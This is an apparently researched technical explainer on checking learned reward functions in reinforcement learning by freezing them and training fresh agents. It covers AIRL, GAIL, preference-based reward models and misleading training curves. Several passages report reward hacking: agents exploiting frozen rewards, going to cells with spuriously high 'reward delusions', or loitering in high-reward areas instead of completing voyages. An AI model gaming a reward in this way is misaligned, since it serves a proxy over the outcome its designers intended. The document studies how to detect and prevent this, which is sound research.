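# Testing a Learned Reward Function by Training New Agents on It

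## What a learned reward is and what a retraining test asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error while a reward function scores what it does. Designers can write down the reward for a board game, such as one point for a win and nothing for a loss, but this is hard for many other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers therefore infer a reward function from data, usually demonstrations of the task or human judgements about it. This inferred function is called a learned reward, and in most cases it is a neural network. The true reward is the one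 the designers want maximised. In test environments they know the true reward and hide it from the learning algorithm, so that they can check the learned reward against it.

A retraining test checks a finished learned reward by freezing it, training a new agent on it from a random start, and scoring that agent on the true reward. Most methods train one agent while the reward is still changing, and papers have mostly reported how well that co-trained agent performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a co-trained agent can behave well while a new agent trained on the same finished reward does badly.

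### The basic terms

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The dynamics are the rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function assigns a number to the step. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, typically a probability for every action in every state. The return is the total reward over an episode, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

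G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaged over starting states and chance. A policy's regret is the optimal policy's expected return minus its own. If the optimal policy in a maze earns 10 on average and a retrained agent earns 7, the agent's regret is 3.

Regret is measured on policies, so the regret of a learned reward is the regret of the policies it produces. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) call this suboptimality in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They take the best policy for the learned reward, score it on the true reward, and subtract that score from the best achievable one. This definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward. Retrained agents often don't, so the measured regret can come from a bad reward, poor training, or both.

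### Learning a reward from demonstrations

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Since real experts make mistakes, many later methods assume only that better behaviour is more likely. In the maximum-entropy version, for a deterministic environment, the probability that the expert produces a given trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is proportional to the exponential of its return. The algorithm then looks for a reward under which the recorded demonstrations are probable. Turning those exponentials into probabilities requires summing over every possible trajectory, which is infeasible in a large environment.

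Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the sum by training a policy to supply the comparison cases. It starts with a set of expert trajectories and alternates:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train a classifier, the discriminator, to separate the expert's steps from the policy's.
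3. Compute a new reward from the discriminator.
4. Update the policy on that reward, then return to step 1.

The discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, which the algorithm can look up, and f is the network it has to learn. D estimates the probability that the step came from the expert. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. The learned reward is f, and −log π is a bonus for actions the policy seldom takes, which keeps it exploring.

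Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for some action and the policy takes that action with probability 0.2. Then D is 0.75, and the policy receives a signal of log 3, about 1.1, for taking the action. This makes the policy take it more often. When the action's probability reaches 0.6, D has fallen to one half and the signal to zero. If the same happens for every state and action, the discriminator can do no better than guess, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities.

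The researchers keep f as the learned reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an older, related method, also trains a policy against a discriminator, but its discriminator doesn't have this form. By the end of training, GAIL's discriminator also outputs one half everywhere, and because it doesn't separate a reward from the policy, GAIL produces only a policy.

### Learning a reward from preferences

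Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate, so Christiano and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy trained on the current reward estimate, people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons so far. As in AIRL, the agent and the reward develop together.

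The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Write R₁ and R₂ for the learned reward summed over each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability that a judge prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts who wins. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The team also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same model as the standard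 basis for the reward models of language models, with pairs of written responses in place of clips.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out a mismatch in this procedure. Researchers fit the reward to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and the resulting policies may be suboptimal. High accuracy on the clips people judged doesn't show what the network will output in states that none of those clips contained.

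### Why behaviour never pins a reward down

Ng and Russell called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because every policy is optimal for it. Even if such trivial rewards are ruled out, several kinds of changes to a reward do not change the optimal policy.

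Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behavior is best. If one route through a maze is worth 10 and another 7, a learned reward with 1,000 and 700 instead leads to the same choice. Adding a constant to every step is also harmless if the agent cannot change the length of the episode, since every return then rises by the same amount. If the agent can end the episode, the constant can change which behavior is best. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the agent gains 1 point for each step it stays inside, so it does best by never leaving.

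Reward shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add a term to the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode, whatever the term adds on arrival in a state it subtracts again, suitably discounted, on departure. Everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, provided Φ is zero at terminal states. The policy has no influence on where it starts, so, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes, the ranking of all policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved a converse: beyond shaping and positive linear changes, any alteration may produce suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the environment.

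Shaping can even make a reward better to train on. A potential that rises as the agent nears its goal rewards each step in the right direction, which can make learning much faster. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks agents trained from human comparisons beat agents trained on the true reward, and they suggest that the human feedback may have produced a better-shaped reward.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed the ambiguity left by many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each. Observing an optimal policy leaves a lot of ambiguity. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise leave less, because the rate at which judges pick the worse clip shows how far apart the two clips' rewards are, whereas perfectly consistent judges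 would give only an ordering. If the clips are of equal length, a constant added to the reward at every step still cancels out of the formula. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalising the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

This ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use, which is the condition Skalse and colleagues set. But it makes comparing two rewards number by number nearly useless. Some distances ignore shaping and scale, such as the one in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), but looking at the behaviour a reward produces is more direct. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) does this for maze navigation and a simulated kitchen, measuring success rates and completed subtasks. For two higher-dimensional manipulation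 tasks, it checks only whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. This is weaker evidence, because a new agent has to get from bad behaviour to good through states that may appear in neither set of trajectories.

### Four claims a test can support

The narrowest claim is that the reward can train a new agent in the environment where it was learned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests this for faulty rewards that its method has corrected using human preferences. New policies trained with new random seeds were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair had used, so even this narrow claim should specify the number of training steps.

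A broader claim is that the reward works with another learning algorithm or network architecture. Algorithms explore differently, and a stronger one may find behavior that the reward wrongly scores highly and that a weaker one never reached. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) trained separate agents on finished rewards from *Hybrid-AIRL*, a variant of AIRL that also trains the policy to copy the expert's actions directly. They used PPO for control tasks and DQN for poker. Each task had only one of the two algorithms, so the experiment does not show that a given reward works with both.

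Another claim is that the reward carries over to changed dynamics or a changed task, as when Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a maze or disabled two legs of a simulated ant. The ambiguity of rewards becomes a problem here. A shaping term computed from the actual next state cancels under any dynamics. But a network that receives only the state and the action can't see the next state, so any shaping it learns depends on where each action led in the original environment. If a wall then moves, the shaping no longer cancels. The basic AIRL reward, f, has this fault fully because it scores each action by how the expert would have rated it in the original environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h can capture the shaping, and carry only g over to the new environment.

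There is little theoretical reason to assume such transfer. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for rewards that depend on the next state, many kinds of data from a single environment leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ. More varied data helps. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which one expert is enough for small local changes in the dynamics, and two experts under sufficiently different dynamics are enough for any change.

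In games, another claim is that the reward works against other opponents. For each player, the opponent is part of the dynamics because the next state depends on the opponent's move, so a new opponent amounts to a new environment. Silue and colleagues trained their poker agents against an opponent that plays at random. Always raising makes money against such a player, so they also tested these agents against an agent trained on the game's payoff, the standard reward for poker.

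### Who needs the test

Someone who wants one working policy may need none of these claims. McKinney and colleagues say that if a passable policy in the exact training environment is enough, one can keep the co-trained agent and discard the reward. They add that such a method hardly deserves the name of reward learning, because the reward is only a means of learning a policy. Silue and colleagues observe that the setting that gives the best co-trained policy may not give the best reward for training a separate agent, so a designer may have to decide which to favour when tuning a method.

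The test matters to anyone who plans to reuse the reward, such as a laboratory that will train a larger network on it or a robotics team that learns a reward in simulation and optimises it on a real machine. Each needs a claim that covers its planned use, and the robotics team would learn little from a good result in the original environment.

Researchers who want to know what a person or an animal wants also need the inferred preferences to be the demonstrator's own. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is crucial for understanding motives but does not much matter for imitation. A retraining test in one environment cannot show whether the preferences are the demonstrator's own, because a reward based on quite different motives may train exactly the same behaviour there.

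## Why the curves recorded during reward learning can mislead

A retraining test requires at least one more training run, while researchers already have measurements from the run that produced the reward. Papers usually plot the discriminator's loss, the return under the learned reward, the co-trained agent's true return, or how closely the agent's actions match the expert's. All of these can look good even when the finished reward cannot be used to train a new agent.

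### Discriminator loss

In adversarial methods such as AIRL and GAIL, the discriminator's loss curve measures how well it separates the expert's steps from the agent's. The loss is usually the average of −log D on expert steps and −log(1 − D) on the agent's steps, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. If D is one half everywhere, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Readers tend to take a loss that settles near this value as a sign that the agent now behaves like the expert.

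A discriminator that has learned nothing gives the same number. A freshly initialised GAIL network outputs roughly one half for every input, and a network that is too small or gets too few updates may continue to do so. Even if the agent really does match the expert, the loss depends only on states that one of them currently visits. In AIRL, f could take any value elsewhere without changing the loss.

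In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) checked how closely a simulated humanoid's motions matched the demonstrations as it learned to walk. They used adversarial motion priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input. They trained the agent on 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, then froze it and retrained the discriminator against it. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, and its output on the agent's motions fell to zero. So a loss near 0.69 during joint training doesn't necessarily mean that the motions match, because the discriminator may just be lagging behind the latest policy.

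A very low discriminator loss is no better a sign. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes how, early in training, the agent's motions differ so much from the expert's that the discriminator classifies everything correctly. Every action then gets about the same score, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Adversarial training often works anyway. Diwan and colleagues found that AMP, an adversarial method, came closer to the expert's poses than their own non-adversarial method on four of six motions, and they call the reason an open question.

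### Return under the learned reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a rising return means the agent is improving, because one fixed function scores every episode. During reward learning, the reward function itself changes. If the curve climbs from 50 to 80, the agent may have improved, or the newer reward function may score the same behaviour higher.

Diwan and colleagues isolated the second effect. They trained the walking humanoid for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating the policy and kept training the discriminator. The unchanged policy's scores still varied widely, though less so when it had trained for longer.

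Each adversarial update also lowers the score of the agent's current behavior relative to the expert's, so the agent's curve can stay flat or fall even when the agent is improving. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the gap between expert and agent under the current reward for the first 100,000 steps. They found that the updates could keep widening the gap even while the agent slowly got better at each reward it faced.

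In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) train an agent from one demonstration by rewarding it for reaching states from which it could rejoin the expert's path in a single step. On three of five simulated robots, the return under the learned reward rose and then fell over 3 million steps, but the true return did not follow this pattern. They think the discriminator became more accurate as the agent collected more data near the expert's path.

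To correct for this, they divide the agent's return by the return that the same reward gives the expert's demonstration. If an update halves every score, the agent's return might fall from 400 to 200 and the expert's from 500 to 250, but the ratio stays at 0.8. This relative return tracked the true return on all five robots, and the team uses it to choose among saved policies. It is a weak check on the reward, though, because a constant reward gives a ratio of exactly 1 to any agent whose episodes are as long as the expert's.

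The arbitrary scale of a learned reward also makes these curves hard to interpret. McKinney and colleagues normalise their learned reward much as Christiano and colleagues did, so that settings such as the learning rate keep working. This is sensible for training, but a typical step then scores about zero whether the agent is a beginner or an expert, so the curve is a poor measure of the agent's skill.

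The zero point of the reward also matters if the agent can end the episode. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) warns that a learned reward may be mostly negative, which encourages the agent to finish as early as possible. If a robot receives −1 per step, it collects −1,000 by walking for 1,000 steps but only −20 by falling over after 20, so the curve rises steeply as the robot learns to fall over.

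One way to make the curve readable is to finish learning the reward before any agent trains on it. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes such a reward, built from a diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from data) trained on the expert's actions:

r = exp(−w‖ε̂ − ε‖²)

ε is noise added to the agent's action, ε̂ is the frozen model's estimate of that noise, and w sets how sharply the reward falls. When the action resembles the expert's, the estimate is good and the reward is close to 1. Since the model never changes, early and late scores are comparable. Diwan and colleagues also learn their reward in advance, but they switch between blurrier and sharper versions of it as the agent improves, so their scores are comparable only between switches. In either case, a steadily rising score shows only that the agent is getting better at earning the learned reward, and the score would rise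 just as steadily if that reward were wrong.

### True return of the co-trained agent

In a test environment, researchers can also score the co-trained agent on the true reward. The resulting curve is the most informative of the usual ones, but also the easiest to read too much into. A good agent does not show that the final learned reward is good, because the agent was trained on a sequence of rewards and the researchers keep only the last.

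Suppose a maze has three exits and the expert always uses exit A. The agent first tries exit B, then exit C, and the reward for each drops in turn. Once the agent has stopped visiting B, the training data no longer keep B's reward low, and changes elsewhere in the network may raise it again. The agent then finds A and stays there because it almost never tries anything else. Its true return is perfect. But a new agent has not settled on A, and if the frozen reward is higher at B than at A, it will learn to leave by B.

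Fu and colleagues describe this problem in AIRL. The reward tends to explain behaviour only near the current policy and can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this effect, they train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* reuses a reward from an earlier iteration because the final one may be overfitted.

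The theory of adversarial methods has the same gap. Ren and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned behaviour falls short of the expert's:

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ Reg_π(T)/T + H · Reg_f(T)/T

J is the expected return, π_E the expert's policy, r the true reward, H the length of an episode and T the number of rounds. The policy π̄ is a mixture of the policies from all T rounds. Reg_π(T) bounds the total shortfall of these policies relative to the expert, with each policy scored on its own round's reward. Reg_f(T) bounds how much worse the chosen rewards were at distinguishing the agent from the expert than the best single reward in hindsight. If both grow more slowly than T, the mixture eventually performs about as well as the expert.

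The bound covers the policies and gives no guarantee about any single reward, including the last. Each reward only has to score the expert above the current agent. Ren and colleagues give a small tree of choices in which the expert's path is not optimal under any of the rewards the algorithm may pick, so an agent that fully optimised one of those rewards would leave that path.

Some of the co-trained agent's skill may come from training signals other than a reward. Chiang and colleagues trained one version of their agent on both their new reward and a loss for copying the expert's actions directly. Without the copying loss, the average true return on the Ant robot fell from 6,434 to 3,995, while on Walker2d it barely changed (6,312 against 6,281). A reader who saw only the first version's curve would have credited the reward with all of the agent's skill.

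A good co-trained agent can still come with a good reward. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards of two methods came close to the expert's true return. But the comparison left out AIRL's rewards on tasks where AIRL's own agent had done poorly. Omitting them is a reasonable way to save computing time if a weak co-trained agent implies a weak reward, but McKinney and colleagues found a case where the weaker co-trained agent came with the better reward.

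### Agreement with the expert's actions

This curve compares the agent's actions with the expert's in the states the expert recorded, often as a mean squared difference. It is popular because it can be computed without the true reward. But the calculation also leaves out the learned reward, so it can't show whether that reward is good. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions, directly improves this measure without learning a reward.

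High agreement doesn't guarantee a good policy, because small errors can lead the agent into states that the expert's demonstrations don't cover. When Chiang and colleagues trained behavioural cloning on a single demonstration for each of their five robots, it did not reach the expert's level on any of them. Low agreement can be harmless, for example if two routes are equally short and the agent prefers a different one from the expert.

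Such measures are more reliable for choosing policies. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and found that proxies for the true reward were often enough to pick good training settings. Their result concerns how well the trained agents perform, and a setting can produce a good agent without producing a good reward function.

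### A bigger training budget can produce a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program replaced the human judge and chose between clips with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true reward. Each run of reward learning collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds.

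The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same and varied how long the co-trained agent trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they ran reward learning ten times, froze the ten reward functions, and trained five new agents on each with the same algorithm and settings.

New agents trained on the learned rewards did worse as the budget grew, even though the co-trained agents improved. Choosing the budget by the co-trained agent's curve would have selected the worst rewards for training new agents.

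The team's explanation is data coverage. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, nearly all the clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, while in one from a 1-million-step run they covered the whole range from bad to good. This explanation is plausible given how long the agent practises between rounds, which is 160,000 steps in the longer run and 20,000 in the shorter one. In the longer run, the agent becomes competent within a few rounds, so most of the comparisons are between two good clips. These teach the network to tell good running from slightly better running. But a new agent starts by flailing, and the network has been trained on few examples of how flailing turns into running.

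The co-trained agent doesn't face this problem. It learned to run in the early rounds, when the clips still showed clumsy behaviour, and it keeps that skill in its weights. McKinney and colleagues also rescored the agent's stored experience with the newest reward after every round, so it did not keep learning from outdated scores.

They offer the coverage explanation as a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't confirm it or rule it out. A better test would keep the 8-million-step budget, add clips of beginners to the comparisons, and see whether performance in retraining recovers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* provides some indirect support. Its method learns a correction to a hand-written reward by comparing the current agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy. Replacing a sensible reference policy with a randomly initialised one barely changed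 the results, and the paper concludes that the reference policy's coverage matters more than its skill. Good coverage may therefore help explain why new agents did well on the repaired rewards. But the method also discourages corrections that the comparisons don't require, so a beginner probably still gets something close to the hand-written reward in states the comparisons don't cover.

The comparisons may also miss behaviour that a new agent reaches only by training for more steps than the repair used. Because of the decline in glucose monitoring, the same paper advises training a new agent for about as many steps as the repair.

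### Two rooms and an ensemble

In HalfCheetah, it is somewhat unclear whether a retrained agent failed because of the reward or because its own training went badly. McKinney and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a small grid world by computing a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward instead of training one. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room. The true reward function rewards the agent for staying inside.

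With a single reward network, results varied widely over 20 random seeds. Some new policies did much better than the co-trained agent from the same run, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The researchers then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. They normalised each network's output separately and used the average as the reward. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its co-trained agent. The co-trained agents performed about the same as before, so their curves did not show that the reward had improved.

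The failures came from the outside room. Co-trained agents mostly stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside, and the network's output there was close to arbitrary. In some outside cells it was higher than anywhere inside. McKinney and colleagues call these errors reward delusions. The co-trained agent seldom went near those cells, but a policy optimised from scratch for the frozen reward goes straight to the one with the highest value.

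Averaging helps because the five networks rarely make the same mistake. Suppose every network gives the inside cells a reward of 3, and one network wrongly gives an outside cell 12. If the other four give that cell −2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 2, and staying inside is again the better choice. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging five networks reduces the typical error to about 45% of that of a single network. Averaging helps less if all five make the same error, which is likely when they share a gap in the data and have the same architecture.

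### How far these results reach

McKinney and colleagues also varied the budget in a plain 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner, and the budget effect did not appear there. Both kinds of agent improved at first and then levelled off, and the retrained agents did slightly better than the co-trained ones. Beyond 400,000 steps, the learned rewards moved further from the true reward, as measured by a distance that ignores shaping and scale, but the policies newly trained on them did not get worse. The team suggests that in such a small environment the co-trained agent either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, so a retrained agent does no worse, or explores too little for reward learning to work.

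They acknowledge other limits. Their environments and true rewards are simple, and the HalfCheetah reward is close to a linear function of the network's inputs. New agents have also failed on frozen rewards in Atari games, but it is unclear whether the cause is the same. Ensembles and smaller budgets helped here but may not help in larger systems. The HalfCheetah rewards were also single networks, so the experiments don't show whether an ensemble would have removed the budget effect.

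The failures are well established in these settings, and they are enough to show that the co-trained agent's return can't substitute for retraining. It is much less certain which design choices prevent them.

| Curve | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator loss | Whether the current discriminator can tell the agent from the expert | Whether the reward is any use in states that neither of them visits |
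| Return under the learned reward | Whether the agent is improving while the reward stays fixed | Progress across reward updates, or whether the reward is right |
| True return of the co-trained agent | How good that one policy is | Whether the final reward can train another agent |
| Agreement with the expert's actions | How closely the policy copies the expert in recorded states | How the policy behaves elsewhere, or anything about the reward |

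## How to freeze a reward and train new agents on it

The result of a retraining test depends on many choices, such as which version of the reward to keep, how to scale it and how long to train on it. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the scores can bias the result without meaning to, so it is best to write the choices down beforehand.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Reward learning changes the reward function with every update, and researchers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. The simplest rule, which requires no judgement, is to freeze the last checkpoint. But adversarial training keeps changing the reward, so the last checkpoint may happen to be a poor one. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the final checkpoint and five others drawn at random from the last million steps of reward learning. Testing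 all six shows whether the result depends on when the run stopped, but it takes six times as much retraining as testing one.

A rule for choosing a checkpoint can also use held-out data. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from 3,186 voyages of cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. For one reward, a weighted sum of features such as ice thickness and distance to the destination, they kept the checkpoint that best predicted the ships' moves on a separate set of voyages (iteration 40 of 200). This rule works for real tasks too, but a reward that predicts well may still train new agents badly, as this one later did.

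The rule for choosing which reward to freeze should not use the true return, because nobody can compute it in the tasks where people need a learned reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did use it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, where they froze the reward from the run whose agent had scored best. Training agents on ten checkpoints and reporting only the best result would be worse, because that amounts to fitting the reward to the test.

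### What to export from AIRL

AIRL trains its policy on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, where π is the current policy. Freezing this whole signal after the run also freezes the log π term, so the reward for new agents would still depend on the old policy.

During reward learning, the −log π bonus for an action shrinks as the policy takes that action more often. In a frozen signal the bonus stays fixed, so it keeps rewarding actions the old policy rarely took. Suppose the expert takes the left door 90% of the time and the right door 10%, and f has learned the logarithms of these probabilities. If the old policy does the same, the signal is zero for both doors and a new agent learns nothing. If the old policy instead goes left 99% of the time, the signal is log(0.9/0.99), about −0.1, for the left door and log(0.1/0.01), about 2.3, for the right. A new agent would then learn to take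 the right door, which the expert usually avoids.

Neither f nor g contains this term, so either can be exported. If the new agent needs an exploration bonus, its algorithm can compute one from its own policy. In basic AIRL, f is the only candidate. In the version that splits f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), the choice depends on the planned use. In the original environment, the shaping from h is harmless if h is treated as zero after an episode ends, and it helps the agent learn because h approximates the reward the agent can still expect from each state. But Fu and colleagues meant only g for other environments. An agent's success with f does not show that g alone is enough, so researchers should test the function they plan to reuse.

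An ordinary discriminator like GAIL's doesn't allow this separation. If it is as accurate as possible, log D − log(1 − D) equals log p_E − log p_π, where p_E and p_π measure how often the expert and the old policy take a given step. The network outputs only this difference, so there is no way to remove the old policy's term. Once the policy matches the expert, the difference is zero everywhere.

In practice, such signals can still train agents. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze several and trained new agents to steer ships to their destinations, with three random seeds for each signal:

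| Frozen signal | Voyages that reached the destination |
|---|---|
| g, from AIRL with a separate shaping term | 81% ± 6 |
| −log(1 − D), from GAIL | 62% ± 11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), from an ordinary discriminator | 59% ± 1 |
| None (random policy) | 9% |

GAIL's signal presumably worked because its discriminator could still distinguish the expert from the policy when training stopped. The results favour g, but each signal came from a different learner, so the choice of which signal to export may explain only part of the gap.

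### Freezing the reward and fixing its scale

Stopping updates to the weights isn't always enough to freeze a reward network. To prevent overfitting, the reward network of Ibarz and colleagues adds noise to its input, switches off random parts of itself (dropout) and rescales its internal values using averages over the current batch (batch normalisation). If these stay active during retraining, the same screen can earn a different reward each time. Freezing should therefore also turn off the noise and dropout and fix the averages.

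The reward's scale also needs fixing. In theory, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is best, but learning algorithms are sensitive to it. McKinney and colleagues note that the learning rate should fall in proportion as rewards grow. In the Arctic study, one older program produced rewards in the thousands, and agents trained on them reached the destination on 35% of voyages, give or take 24 points across seeds. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues think the reward contained usable information but had an unsuitable scale. Adding a shaping term raised the success rate to 43%, but with three seeds and so much variation, the increase could be chance.

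One option is to compute the shift and scale once from a fixed set of data. Ibarz and colleagues normalized their reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips that judges had compared. They chose 0.05 by trial and error. If the raw rewards on those clips have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, a raw reward of 25 becomes (25 − 5) × 0.005 = 0.1. They repeated the normalization every 100,000 steps because their reward was still changing, which isn't necessary for a frozen reward.

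The alternative is a running normaliser, which keeps adjusting the scale to the rewards the new agent receives. McKinney and colleagues used one when they retrained agents in HalfCheetah. It works better when an untrained agent's rewards are far from those in the original data. However, the same step then earns different amounts early and late in training, so the agent's reward is not strictly frozen. Researchers who use a running normaliser should also log the network's raw output, so that they can compare results from different points in training.

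If the agent can end the episode, subtracting the mean reward can change which behaviour is best, so it is safer only to rescale the reward. Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the ends of games from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous episode. Scale also matters for algorithms that add a bonus for acting randomly, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises the reward plus α times the randomness of the policy. For a fixed α, multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by 10, so a larger scale produces a less random agent.

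### Starting the new agents from scratch

A new agent should start with random weights in every network it trains, including the one that estimates future reward, and with no stored experience. Otherwise it may inherit skills it could not have learned from the frozen reward. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also withheld the expert demonstrations. On tasks where random exploration almost never succeeds, supplying them may be reasonable, but then a good result shows only that the reward works together with demonstrations.

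*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an easier test that freezes the reward model after an initial phase but continues training the same agent. These agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. In another task, Absent Supervisor, the agent exploited the frozen reward and its performance collapsed. The five successes are encouraging, but they don't show that the rewards could have trained a new agent from scratch.

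Language models are too expensive to train from random weights for each test. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the reward a language model was trained on, starts the new policy from the same model as the original policy and uses the same training settings. This is the closest equivalent to training from scratch, although the new policy already has most of its abilities at the start.

### The same algorithm or a stronger one

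The natural first test is to train the new agent with the original algorithm and settings. If the co-trained agent learned the task with them and the new agent doesn't, the algorithm is unlikely to be too weak for the task. Some methods have no original algorithm to match. For example, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* learns its reward entirely from recorded data and evaluates it by training a SAC agent on it.

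Retraining with a different algorithm can make a learned reward look better or worse. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, which reuses old experience, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's behaviour. They used each algorithm both inside AIRL and for retraining, in mazes with a new layout and on simulated ants with altered legs. When they used SAC to retrain agents on rewards learned with PPO, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained with SAC on the true reward. Agents retrained with PPO on the same learned rewards did worse, so a test with PPO alone would have underrated those rewards.

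New agents performed poorly when trained on rewards learned with SAC, whichever algorithm was used for retraining. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SAC's bonus for randomness. They prove that a reward learned with this bonus contains an extra term based on the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities. That policy depends on the original dynamics, so the reward does too. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same combination, PPO for learning the reward and SAC for retraining, on the grounds that reusing old experience adds too much variance to reward learning.

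A stronger agent can also do worse. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues on hand-written rewards, in which larger policy networks sometimes earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. Anyone who plans to use the reward with a stronger algorithm should therefore also test it with that algorithm.

### Training past the original budget

An agent needs time to find loopholes, so a reward can pass a short test and still fail later. The new agent should train for at least as many steps as the co-trained agent did, and preferably for as long as anyone plans to train on the reward. The Arctic test used 12,800 episodes per new agent, compared with 32,000 for the agents trained alongside the neural-network rewards. The performance of new agents trained on those rewards stayed stable, but it might have got worse in a full-length run.

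New agents can get worse at the task as they train for longer. With the Arctic reward built as a weighted sum, they at first reached the destination on up to 38.5% of voyages, but this fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in areas with a high reward. In the pandemic simulation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, however, agents improved further when they trained past the original budget.

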